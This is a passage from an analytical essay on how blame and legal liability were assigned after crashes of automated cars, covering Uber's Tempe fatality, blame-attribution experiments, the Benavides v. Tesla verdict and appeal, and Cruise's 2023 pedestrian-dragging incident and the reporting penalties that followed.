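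Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, which in Arizona means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. The offense requires a worse state of mind than negligent homicide but does not require a death, so Vasquez was not convicted of killing Herzberg. A plea bargain reflects what both sides were willing to accept, so it is weak evidence of how much blame she deserves.

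Vasquez was unlucky to be charged with homicide, compared with other sober drivers who kill someone and stay at the scene. On Long Island, such drivers were very unlikely to face any charge. But most drivers who kill someone have not been watching television, or at least nobody can prove that they were. Investigators could see where Vasquez was looking because Uber had a camera in the car, though it seldom used the camera to supervise its test drivers. They almost never have such a record after an ordinary fatal crash.

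### If one person had made all of Uber's choices

Because Polk gave no reasons, her letter doesn't show whether Uber did nothing seriously wrong or whether its wrongs were divided among too many people to prosecute. One way to find out is to imagine that a single inventor wrote the software, switched off the Volvo's automatic braking, hired Vasquez and sent her out alone. We can then ask whether the inventor was reckless or criminally negligent under Arizona law, either of which requires a gross failure of care.

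The developer is not negligent merely because her software makes mistakes. Every developer starts with an unfinished system, and the NTSB accepted that such a system will fail. She also had a respectable reason for the one-second delay, which was to avoid braking for false alarms. Uber's cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents in self-driving mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not say that sudden braking caused these, but a developer with that record would have reason to be cautious about it. The rule against braking just to soften an impact is harder to defend, because it took effect only after the system had spent a second confirming the danger, when a false alarm had become less likely.

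Switching off the Volvo's automatic braking was reasonable only if the developer replaced it with something as good, and she did not. She also knew that people cross away from crosswalks. Uber trained its test drivers for this with motorised dummies on a closed course, and the drivers told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians. Using software that did not allow for them was an acceptable risk only if the person at the wheel would reliably make up for it.

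All of these choices relied on the test driver. Yet the inventor removed the second person from the car, learned that 18 test drivers had used phones, and still did not check the recordings routinely. She looked mostly when someone complained, so she had reason to think that more drivers had used phones. By then she had good evidence that test drivers, her last safeguard, were unreliable. This looks like a gross failure of care, and a jury could reasonably call it criminally negligent.

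Recklessness would be harder to prove. Her lawyer could argue that she cared whether people died, because she banned phones, trained people for three weeks and dismissed half of those she caught using them. A prosecutor would need evidence that she saw how the risks combined and went ahead anyway. The NTSB's report contains no such evidence, though finding it was not the agency's job.

Unlike Uber, the imaginary inventor knows everything. In a real company, one person may know about the radar and another about the phones, so it can be hard to find anyone whose own fault was serious, and countries differ in how far their homicide laws let prosecutors combine several people's faults. But putting the facts together at Uber was a safety manager's job, and the company had never appointed a dedicated one, so its ignorance isn't much of an excuse.

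Polk's conclusion may still have been correct under criminal law. Ordinary negligence is not a crime in Arizona, and prosecutors must prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, so her letter is not evidence that Uber was blameless.

### Was Vasquez a moral crumple zone?

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, blaming the person nearest the machine protects the people who built it or decided how to use it. Vasquez is an obvious candidate for the term, since she is the only person convicted over Herzberg's death.

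Whether Vasquez barely controlled the car is less obvious. She could have switched the system off at any moment by braking or steering, and her training had covered pedestrians who step into the road. An article in the *Arizona State Law Journal* questions whether it is reasonable to expect her, or anyone, to respond instantly, but she would have had two to four seconds if she had been looking. Her attention did not simply wander, since she had put the phone in the console a quarter of an hour before she set off, and a show played on it throughout the drive. Nine of her colleagues had already lost their jobs for breaking the same rule.

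The case against the people who designed her job is that hardly anyone could do it well for long. The NTSB reviewed research on air traffic control, aviation and industrial monitoring, and concluded that people are very poor at watching an automated system for failures. They get worse as failures become rarer, so improving the software makes the supervisor less reliable. Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. Uber let its test drivers go up to four and a half hours before a compulsory break, many times longer than McDermid and Porter's experts thought anyone could concentrate.

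Uber also divided the work poorly between the car and the test driver. *Human drivers should not be responsible for accidents caused by autonomous vehicles*, in Science Focus, starts from the idea that robots react faster and people cope better with the unexpected. Uber's one-second delay left the test driver to make the fastest reaction, without any alert and after a long spell with nothing to do.

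The NTSB calls one of Vasquez's long glances a "clear example of deliberate engagement in visual distraction" and her distraction in general "a typical effect of automation complacency". Both descriptions can be true, because boredom makes a phone more tempting without forcing anyone to pick it up. The principle that "ought implies can" excuses a test driver whose mind wanders after half an hour, but not one who streams a television show, since people who can't concentrate for long can still leave their phones in a bag.

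So the label fits Vasquez only in part, though it would fully fit a conscientious test driver. Uber had 254 test drivers in Tempe, and with enough hours on the road, one of them would eventually have looked away at the wrong moment, however hard they tried. If someone had died as a result, Uber would have been just as much at fault as it was in this case, and the driver much less than Vasquez. Her conduct therefore doesn't reduce Uber's fault, though it makes that fault harder to see.

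Vasquez and Uber can each be fully to blame for Herzberg's death, as when two drivers race each other and one of them hits somebody. Herzberg would probably have lived if either Vasquez had watched the road or Uber had kept the Volvo's automatic braking on. The injustice is that the blame stopped at Vasquez, and the remedy is to examine the conduct of Uber's managers as closely as investigators examined hers.

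### Experiments on whom people blame

Elish's idea implies that people will blame the human in such cases more than the facts justify. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, tested a similar claim in five studies. Participants in the United States read about a car that kills a pedestrian. One driver, human or machine, controls the car, and a second one monitors and can override the first. In some versions the first driver is on a safe course and the second swerves into the pedestrian. In others, which resemble the Uber crash, the first driver is heading for the pedestrian and the second fails to step in. Participants then rated, on 100-point scales, how much the human and the car (or the company that made it) were to blame and, in the first three studies, how far each had caused the death.

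When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver far more, whether it was human or machine. When both made a mistake, they blamed the human more:

| Study | Participants in the analysis | Version | Extra points for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short written story | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Short written story | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | Choice between hitting one person and hitting five | 3.6 |
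| 4 | 375 | Realistic news article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, nationally representative | Same news article | 2.6 |

The gap arose because people blamed the machine less when a human was involved. In the second study, the machine's side scored 75.6 when it drove alone and 59.5 when it drove under a human who also failed to act. Awad and colleagues infer that juries might treat manufacturers too leniently, and that regulators should set the safety standards.

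Their evidence supports the direction of the effect much better than its size. The fourth and fifth studies used the same article, but the gap shrank from 10.7 points to 2.6 when the participants came from a representative sample instead of an online marketplace for paid tasks. The representative sample gave both the human and the machine's side scores in the high sixties, which is far from one party absorbing the blame for the other.

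*The Double Standard of Ownership* (2025) notes that people generally blame artificial agents less than humans but often blame self-driving cars more than human drivers for similar accidents. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), which studies how mock jurors reassign fault when they can no longer assign it to an AI system, reviews the same conflict. It contrasts Awad and colleagues with Franklin and colleagues, whose participants blamed automated drivers more in every situation tested. The two results are compatible, because a machine may attract less blame when it shares a car with a careless human, and more than a human would when it crashes alone.

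Blame judgments may also depend on how researchers ask the question. *The Double Standard of Ownership* reports experiments in which participants judged both owners and the agents they owned, and never blamed the agent more than its owner. It warns that asking about both parties at once may prompt people to compare them, and that people who judge only one party might blame that party more. Awad and colleagues asked every participant about both the human and the machine's side.

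Some people blame a car's occupant even when the occupant has no control over it. *完全自动驾驶车辆事故的责任归属*, an article on responsibility for accidents with fully automated cars, reports seven experiments with 2,668 participants. They judged accidents that injured a pedestrian in the same way, but the person in the car was the owner of a driverless car, a passenger in a driverless taxi, or a passenger in an ordinary taxi. None of the three could control the vehicle, yet participants held the two in driverless cars more responsible than the one in the ordinary taxi.

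The people in the vehicle may also hold themselves responsible for a crash. In *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026) asked 34 staff at a fire station in Himeji, Japan, who would be most responsible if a self-driving ambulance crashed while the crew did not have to steer or use the pedals.

| Most responsible party | Normal driving | Emergency driving |
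|---|---|---|
| Crew on board | 21 | 19 |
| Driving system or its manufacturer | 8 | 9 |
| Fire department | 5 | 6 |

The 18 who chose the crew both times gave it about 85% of the responsibility. The fire station's staff seemed unusually willing to serve as a moral crumple zone for a company like Uber, though one participant would refuse to switch on automated driving at all if the driver might be blamed for a crash. A single station is too small a sample for general conclusions, and its staff may have been expressing professional pride more than a theory of blame.

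Yamazoe and Yamaguchi cite a study by Li and colleagues, whose participants held manufacturers and the government more responsible when an autonomous vehicle caused a crash than when a human driver did. *Understanding Attitudes toward Autonomous Vehicle in Tort Liability* (Cho et al., 2026) registers a larger trial in which 4,200 people will judge liability in a legal setting, partly to learn whether explaining that liability law aims to prevent harm reduces bias against autonomous vehicles.

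### Why these findings do not settle who deserves blame

These experiments measure what people think, and people can be wrong. If participants blame a passenger in a driverless taxi for a crash the passenger could not have prevented, it is reasonable to doubt their judgment. Their judgments also shift with the comparison the researcher offers, even though the blame a person deserves does not depend on who else is on the questionnaire.

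The experiments don't show that people are biased in favour of companies, or that Uber deserved more blame than it got, because they don't establish what the right judgment would have been. Perhaps participants blamed the machine less because they doubted that a machine can deserve blame in the way that a person can, which is reasonable. Awad and colleagues admit that they do not know what people mean when they blame a car. Some may mean the company, some may want to punish somebody, and some may mean only that the car caused the death, as one might blame a forest fire.

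The stories in the shared-control studies also leave out most of what matters in a real case. Participants read that a human failed to step in and that a machine made a mistake. They did not read that the driver was streaming a television show, which might have raised her score, or that the company had removed the second test driver from its cars to run more of them and had caught 18 other drivers with phones.

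## The Tesla verdict: fault divided between driver and maker

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami divided fault by percentage between the driver and the carmaker in Benavides v. Tesla. No court ever weighed Uber's fault against Vasquez's in Elaine Herzberg's death.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home along Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida, a two-lane road with almost no lighting. He had switched on Autopilot, Tesla's level 2 driver-assistance system. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but McGee was pressing the accelerator and had reached 62. He was on the phone to an airline to book a flight when he dropped the phone and bent down for it, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides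 Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. She died and he was severely injured.

McGee immediately told the emergency operator that he had dropped his phone and hadn't been looking. He later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which is about 11 seconds at his speed. These admissions appear in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), in which Judge Beth Bloom decided what a jury should hear. The order also records that the car had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but neither warned McGee nor braked. Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before the crash and showed a visual alert, which McGee was unlikely to see while reaching for his phone on the floor.

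### What the plaintiffs had to prove

Benavides's family and Angulo settled with McGee and took Tesla to trial on two claims, defective design and failure to warn. Both were strict liability claims, so the plaintiffs did not have to show that anyone at Tesla had been careless. They had to show that the car was defective and that the defect was a substantial cause of the harm, though not necessarily the main one.

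Florida courts use two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a way the maker could reasonably foresee, including misuse. Under the risk-utility test, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and that without it the product was not reasonably safe. Neither test requires a product that can never hurt anyone, and a jury must judge the design by the technology available when the maker built it.

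The plaintiffs argued that the Model S lacked three safeguards. It had no "geofencing" to stop drivers from using Autopilot on roads it was not designed for. It monitored drivers' attention through their hands on the wheel rather than with a camera. Its automatic braking did not cover hazards outside the car's own lane.

A maker has no duty to warn of an obvious danger, so the dispute over warnings was about what counted as one. Tesla said that every driver knows the danger of not watching the road. Bloom thought the question was instead whether it was obvious that a driver could not rely on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and she left that to the jury. A driver can know he is responsible and still badly underestimate the risk of looking away. McGee had testified that he knew it was his job to stop at signs and red lights, but that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would stop for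 a parked car.

Bloom dismissed a third claim, negligent misrepresentation, because Benavides and Angulo were bystanders who had not relied on anything Tesla said. This left them with the weakest legal claim over any misleading advertising, although they had suffered the most from it. They could still sue over the warnings given to McGee, since Florida courts let bystanders bring such claims.

### The evidence on marketing

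Tesla did warn McGee. In the owner's manual, it told drivers to use Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, only on highways and limited-access roads and with full attention. Each time a driver switched Autosteer on, the car displayed a message to keep their hands on the wheel.

Tesla's publicity gave a different impression. A commercial made before McGee bought his car stated that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". Tesla had staged parts of it, and one of its cars crashed during filming. Elon Musk, the chief executive, spoke of "superhuman sensors" and said in 2016 that Teslas on Autopilot were already safer than human drivers. Two days before McGee's crash, he predicted that within about a year human intervention would make driving less safe. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, later concluded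 that the name "Autopilot" was misleading. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, or 7%, thought the car could drive itself.

This evidence bears more on Tesla's conduct than on the cause of this crash. Nobody showed that McGee had seen the commercial, and he did not think Musk's statements had affected his decision to buy the car, although he had probably watched online videos of people driving Teslas without their hands. Mary Cummings, an expert witness for the plaintiffs, admitted that she had no data showing that the name confused users. The 7% who made that mistake were a small minority of the drivers surveyed, but 7% of a large fleet is still a lot of people to mislead about whether they need to watch the road.

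### The evidence on monitoring

The records of McGee's own driving connect Tesla to this crash more directly. When a driver ignored enough warnings to pay attention, the car gave a "strikeout" and disabled Autopilot for the rest of the drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car. He had found that he could get Autopilot back by pulling over and shifting into park, then back into drive. On his last trip he had one strikeout and was one warning away from another. Tesla recorded all of this but did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

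Uber's managers had cameras on their test drivers but seldom looked at the recordings. Tesla is open to a similar criticism, and its position was worse in one respect, because McGee was a customer whom nobody had trained or could fire. Alan Moore, the plaintiffs' other main expert, proposed disabling Autosteer for a week after three forced disengagements, which would have needed no new sensor.

Tesla also had an early outside warning. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the NTSB recommended that six carmakers, including Tesla, limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to check that drivers were engaged. Tesla did not reply. The plaintiffs' experts testified that Cadillac's Super Cruise was already geofenced by 2019. Tesla points out that NHTSA, which has the power to regulate cars, did not take up the NTSB's recommendations, and that industry guidance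 left it to the driver of a level 2 car to decide where to use it. Tesla recalled its cars in 2023 after an NHTSA investigation but still did not geofence Autopilot.

### Tesla's defence

Tesla has defended itself in Autopilot cases by blaming the driver. It won the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking. In Benavides the victims were bystanders, so blaming the driver no longer meant blaming a victim.

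In a motion after the verdict, Tesla (2025) called McGee "reckless in the extreme" and argued that no car in the world could have prevented the crash. He had overridden the cruise control by pressing the accelerator. The cruise control might otherwise have slowed the car, but Tesla asked why any car should stop when its driver is telling it to go. It added that the plaintiffs' experts had not found any car from 2019 with all the features they wanted. Moore had testified, unprompted, that he drove a Model S and thought it the best car he had ever had.

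The complaint about features is weaker than it sounds, because a plaintiff needs only one missing feature that would have prevented the crash, whether or not any rival sold all three together. The argument about causation is much stronger. McGee could have dropped his phone in any car, and drivers without Autopilot also run the stop sign on Card Sound Road. Cummings conceded that it was speculative to say whether McGee would have used his phone without Autopilot. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot had made him complacent over three months. This is plausible, and the NTSB's findings about automation support it, but nobody can establish it for one man on one evening. Bloom held that the plaintiffs did not have to rule out the alternative with certainty.

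The doubt about causation, if justified, affects whether Tesla is to blame for this death, but not whether it was wrong to sell the system as it was. A company can expose the public to an unjustified risk without harming anyone, just as a drunk driver can get home safely.

Tesla also objected to evidence of Musk's predictions, of accidents it considered dissimilar, and of its handling of the crash data. Fortune (2025) reported that the plaintiffs recovered data that helped to reconstruct the moments before the crash, and that Tesla called its earlier failure to hand over the data a mistake. Bloom had rejected the claim that Tesla acted in bad faith over the data. Jurors may well have held the episode against Tesla, but its handling of the data after the crash could not make it more to blame for Benavides's death.

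### The verdict and its arithmetic

The jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla had to pay its 33% share. The jury also awarded punitive damages against Tesla alone.

| | Full amount | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Death of Naibel Benavides Leon | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Injuries to Dillon Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
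| Total compensation | $129 million | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total owed by Tesla | | $242.6 million |

McGee's share was the remaining 67% of the compensation, about $86 million. The plaintiffs had already settled with him for an undisclosed sum. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) infers that the jury accepted the criticisms of where drivers could use Autopilot and of how the car checked their attention.

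Because the plaintiffs sued in strict liability, the jury could have assigned Tesla its 33% share without finding that anyone there did anything wrong. But the jury did have to judge Tesla's conduct before it could award the $200 million.

### How close punitive damages come to criminal fault

Punitive damages are meant to punish a defendant and deter others, so Florida law requires serious fault for them, even in a strict liability case. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025), the jurors had to find either intentional misconduct or gross negligence. Intentional misconduct meant that Tesla knew its conduct was wrong and very likely to injure someone, and continued anyway. Florida defines gross negligence as conduct so reckless that it shows conscious disregard for, or indifference to, other people's lives or safety. For carmakers, the Florida Supreme Court has described the standard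 as a reckless disregard for human life "equivalent to manslaughter".

Florida's civil definition of gross negligence is closer to recklessness in Arizona's criminal code than to criminal negligence, so the Miami jury attributed to Tesla a worse state of mind than Vasquez's original charge of negligent homicide required.

However, the plaintiffs needed only "clear and convincing evidence", which is a higher standard than the balance of probabilities in ordinary civil claims but lower than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required in criminal trials. The jury also did not have to name the person at Tesla who disregarded the danger. If a company's blame is ultimately the blame of its members, as Porter and colleagues think, then the award does not establish what matters most for culpability: who read the NTSB's recommendation, who decided against geofencing, and what they thought would happen.

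Bloom had let the jury consider punitive damages because of evidence that Tesla knew of the danger, that other makers had shown how to avoid it, and that Tesla could have done the same. She wrote that a jury could find from this that Tesla disregarded human life in order to develop its product and maximise profit. In February 2025, a Florida appeal court had refused to allow punitive damages in Tesla v. Banner, another Autopilot case, because Autopilot was state of the art and Tesla had repeatedly warned drivers against misusing it. Bloom distinguished Banner partly because its record contained no such evidence of what Tesla knew and could have done.

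### The February 2026 ruling and the appeal

Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She refused in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, Insurance Journal reported. Adam Boumel, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, said Tesla had put Autopilot on the roads before it was ready or safe. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer before the trial, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historic $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026).

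Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The appeal was still in written arguments in July 2026, when two groups of Tesla's supporters filed briefs.

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which campaigns for free enterprise and limited government, argues that Florida law rules out punitive damages when a maker has met industry standards, has tried to reduce the risk, or is less responsible than someone else. It says all three apply here. It also says Bloom was wrong to discount Banner as a case at an earlier stage, because the plaintiff there asked for punitive damages only after all the evidence was in.

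The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) focuses on incentives. It argues that Tesla could have avoided the lawsuit by offering no driver assistance at all, since the plaintiffs wanted geofencing and a camera pointed at the driver in the Model S because it had Autopilot, and nobody claims that every car sold in 2019 needed them. The brief adds that any safety feature will embolden a few people, and that courts have recognised that even seat belts can be misused.

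This is a serious argument, since a rule that punished companies for adding safety features would lead to more deaths. But the brief's comparison is not close, because seat belts do not take over any of the driver's work and their makers did not advertise them as doing so. Someone who starts to help with a task invites others to depend on that help, and then has to take reasonable care about how they rely on it.

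Florida caps most punitive awards at three times the compensation, and the two sides disagree about which figure to multiply. The plaintiffs use the full $129 million, which allows up to $387 million. Tesla uses its own $42.6 million. It also argues that the US Constitution limits punitive damages here to the amount of the compensation. The possible outcomes are far apart:

| What the appeal court might do | Compensation | Punitive damages | Total |
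|---|---|---|---|
| Uphold the whole verdict | $42.6 million | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Apply the Florida cap to Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
| Limit punitive damages to the compensation | $42.6 million | $42.6 million | $85.1 million |
| Remove punitive damages | $42.6 million | None | $42.6 million |
| Find Tesla not liable | None | None | None |

The court could also order a new trial or reduce the compensation. Tesla calls the compensation excessive because the jury gave Angulo $16 million more than the plaintiffs had asked for.

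Tesla has settled at least four more Autopilot lawsuits since the verdict, including one over the death of a 15-year-old in California, Electrek reports. These settlements did not determine who was at fault. In January 2026 Tesla faced a new claim over a Model X that allegedly veered into oncoming traffic and killed a family of four. A California judge ruled in December 2025 that Tesla's use of the name "Autopilot" was misleading, and Tesla has since dropped the name in that state. The ruling supports the plaintiffs' criticism of the marketing, but not their claim that the marketing led McGee to look away.

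### The Gardena crash: the driver convicted of manslaughter

On 29 December 2019, eight months after the crash in Key Largo, Kevin Aziz Riad's Model S came off a freeway in Gardena, near Los Angeles, with Autopilot engaged. It ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. Prosecutors charged Riad with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. He pleaded no contest, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to two years' probation.

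Both crashes involved the same model of car, a system switched on where it could not work safely, a driver who failed to stop at a junction, and the deaths of people who had nothing to do with Tesla. Yet one case ended with the conviction of a driver and the other with a huge award against the maker. The legal proceedings explain most of the difference. The Los Angeles court was trying only Riad and had to decide whether his own conduct was a crime. It had no reason to assign him a percentage of the blame, because criminal guilt is not divided that way. The Miami jury had to divide responsibility for damages between the driver and Tesla.

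Tesla could therefore share the blame in Gardena even though Riad was convicted, and the verdict against Tesla doesn't excuse McGee. The Florida case is compatible with the Chinese rule that a person who switches on driver assistance is still the driver. Bloom accepted that McGee had to drive the car, but denied that this made him the only one responsible.

### Whether fault is a fixed sum

The jury's percentages had to add up to 100 because they divided compensation for a loss, which should be paid only once, but blame for a death has no fixed total. If a third party had also contributed, for example by letting the stop sign fade, McGee's share of the damages might fall, but he would be no less to blame for looking at the floor of his car while travelling at 62 mph.

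The Washington Legal Foundation argues that because the jury found McGee mostly responsible, punishing Tesla amounts to punishing it for what McGee did. This assumes that more fault for McGee means less for Tesla. But suppose a landlord removes the smoke alarms from a block of flats to save on batteries, despite 23 reports that one tenant falls asleep while smoking. The tenant starts a fire and a neighbour dies. The tenant may well be the main cause of the death, but that doesn't make what the landlord did any better.

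McGee's strikeouts make Tesla's conduct worse, just as the 23 reports make the landlord's worse. Tesla held this evidence of his carelessness before the crash, so the worse his record was, the clearer it was that the company should have acted. More such evidence therefore does not reduce Tesla's fault, as it would if fault were a fixed sum. Unforeseeable recklessness would reduce the maker's fault, for example if a driver sabotaged the car in a way no engineer could have expected.

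One party's wrongdoing can still reduce another's fault by changing what the other knew or could control. If Tesla's publicity persuaded McGee that the car would stop for a parked vehicle, he was less reckless than a driver who looked away knowing it would not. He remains at fault because he knew he had to watch the road and had heard the warnings dozens of times. Wang, who fitted a device to fool his car's monitoring, could not claim this excuse.

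The Chamber of Commerce uses an example to argue that Florida's cap on punitive damages should be based only on a company's share of the loss. Suppose a company is 1% responsible for a loss of $1 million. If the cap applies to the whole loss, the company could owe $3 million in punitive damages on top of $10,000 in compensation. That looks absurd only if the 1% reflects how badly the company behaved. Usually it will, because a jury is unlikely to assign 1% to someone who did something dreadful. But a company might do something dreadful that contributed only slightly to a particular crash, and then a punishment tied to its share would be too small.

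Deciding how much to punish Tesla raises a further difficulty that does not arise for McGee. His wrong lasted a few seconds and harmed two people. Tesla's, if the jury was right, was a design decision that applied to every car it sold with Autopilot, and dozens more lawsuits are under way. If each jury punishes Tesla for the whole decision, the company will pay many times for a single wrong, but if each considers only the crash at hand, the total will depend on how many people happened to die and how many families sued.

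## The Cruise crash: a driverless car with nobody at the wheel

Vasquez and McGee each sat behind a steering wheel, so their conduct as drivers could be examined. On the night of 2 October 2023, an empty driverless taxi ran over a woman in San Francisco and then dragged her about 20 feet along the road. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), developed and operated the car.

The woman survived with severe injuries, but the case still matters for judging deaths. The car's behavior did not depend on how badly she was hurt, so if Cruise was at fault for putting a car on the road that would behave this way, it would have been equally at fault if she had died.

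### Why the car moved off again

In January 2024, Cruise (2024) released an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Cruise had commissioned both and blacked out parts of the technical analysis. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, merged their separate timelines. The timeline below draws on Exponent's figures and Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024).

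The Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, the woman started across the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and then stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the crosswalk; the Cruise car is doing about 5.5 mph and speeding up |
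| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane; it is doing about 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph; the Cruise car, in the next lane, does not react |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 21 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
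| 1.83 | It sets off again, with her underneath |
| 5.8 | The system registers that a wheel is slipping and begins to stop the car |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

The Cruise software chose its response to a collision based on where on the car it estimated the impact to be. After hitting a pedestrian with its front, the car should have made an emergency stop and stayed there. But the woman was so close that the car's own body partly hid her from its lidar, and the software estimated her position incorrectly. It recorded a side collision, for which the response was to pull over to the outermost lane.

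The car was already in the outermost lane, but it moved because the software's map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the system did not accept the spot as a place to stop. The car would probably have stayed still if either error had been absent. One of its cameras had the woman's legs in view throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify or track them. The car stopped after 20 feet only because her body was holding back a wheel. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

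Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so the car did what Cruise had designed it to do with the information it had. Pulling over is often sensible, since a car that stops in traffic can cause another crash or block an ambulance. Cruise's taxis had drawn heavy criticism that summer for getting stuck in the street, and Koopman suspects that this influenced the design. But the car started moving again a twentieth of a second after stopping. Remote staff in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, and by then the car was already moving. According to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Cruise could have prevented the dragging by making the car wait for remote confirmation after it hit a pedestrian.

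### Penalties for the driving and for the reporting

| Consequence | Date | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspends Cruise's driverless permits | October 2023 | Both: the risk to the public, and failing to disclose the dragging |
| Cruise recalls 950 cars | November 2023 | The driving: software that could make a car pull over after a collision when it should stay still |
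| California Public Utilities Commission imposes a $112,500 penalty | July 2024 | The reporting |
| NHTSA imposes a $1.5 million penalty | September 2024 | The reporting |
| Cruise agrees to a $500,000 criminal fine | November 2024 | The reporting |
| GM announces that it will stop funding Cruise's driverless taxis | December 2024 | A business decision, not a penalty |

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026), an article on tracing fault through AI systems, lists the penalties and GM's exit. The fines total about $2.1 million, none of it for running the woman over or dragging her. The recall did concern the driving, and NHTSA investigated whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians, but a recall requires a company to fix its product and does not punish it.

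More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met federal and state regulators on 3 October. Cruise planned to play the full video and wait for questions. The internet connection faltered, so the regulators probably did not see the dragging clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned it. Cruise also left it out of the written reports it sent to NHTSA that day and ten days after the crash.

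Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise, concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a federal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, sets out the deal, under which prosecutors will not pursue the charge if the company keeps to the terms for three years. The company's admission deserves more weight here than the opinion of its own law firm. The firm also did not examine everyone equally closely. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, points out that its report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions.

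Managers lost their jobs, but only the company was charged. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's co-founder and chief executive, resigned, nine executives left, and the company laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Koopman counts eleven departures, including Vogt's, among people involved in briefing regulators. Neither account mentions anyone leaving over how the car behaved after a collision.

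Punishing false reports severely makes sense, because regulators who do not know what went wrong cannot stop it from happening again. But this focus on reporting also meant that no official body decided whether anyone at Cruise was to blame for the dragging. Quinn Emanuel's investigation did not cover the safety of the cars.

### What a human driver would have faced

The San Francisco police judged the Nissan's driver to be most at fault and cited two violations, failing to yield to a pedestrian and leaving the scene of a crash that injured someone. They also cited the woman for a traffic violation. The driver may have hit her through inattention but chose to drive away, which is a crime in California that can lead to prison.

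The Cruise car stayed where it had stopped, and firefighters used its communication system to ask the remote staff to keep it still. But drivers have other duties after a crash, and Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services, though a bystander did. ITU (2021), the United Nations telecommunications agency, reports a survey on what a driverless car should do after a collision, based on the duties in the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic. People cared strongly that it should stop, call the police and record the scene.

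If a person had run over the woman, stopped, and then driven another 20 feet with her under the car, the charge would have depended mostly on what the driver knew. A driver who knew she was there could have faced an assault charge. One who felt the bump and drove on without looking could well have been charged with reckless driving in California, or with causing serious injury by dangerous driving in England. If she had died, the charge could have been manslaughter or causing death by dangerous driving. A confused driver who honestly thought something had only scraped the side of the car might have faced only a lesser charge, though a prosecutor would have asked how anyone could make that mistake.

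None of these offences fitted Cruise, because each concerns how a particular person drove. The remote staff saw what was happening too late to have caused it, and the engineers who designed the pull-over had never heard of the woman. American law allows courts to convict a company of a crime that its employees commit at work, but prosecutors have to find the crime first, as they could with the false report. According to Koopman, a paralegal drafted the first report, and Cruise's deputy general counsel and communications director approved the wording in messages that investigators later read. The pull-over resulted from earlier design decisions by people whom the published record does not identify.

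A prosecutor could still have asked whether a manager was grossly negligent in approving a car that would move by itself after hitting a person. But homicide charges were impossible because the woman had survived, and ordinary driving offences do not easily cover design decisions.

### Treating the computer as a driver

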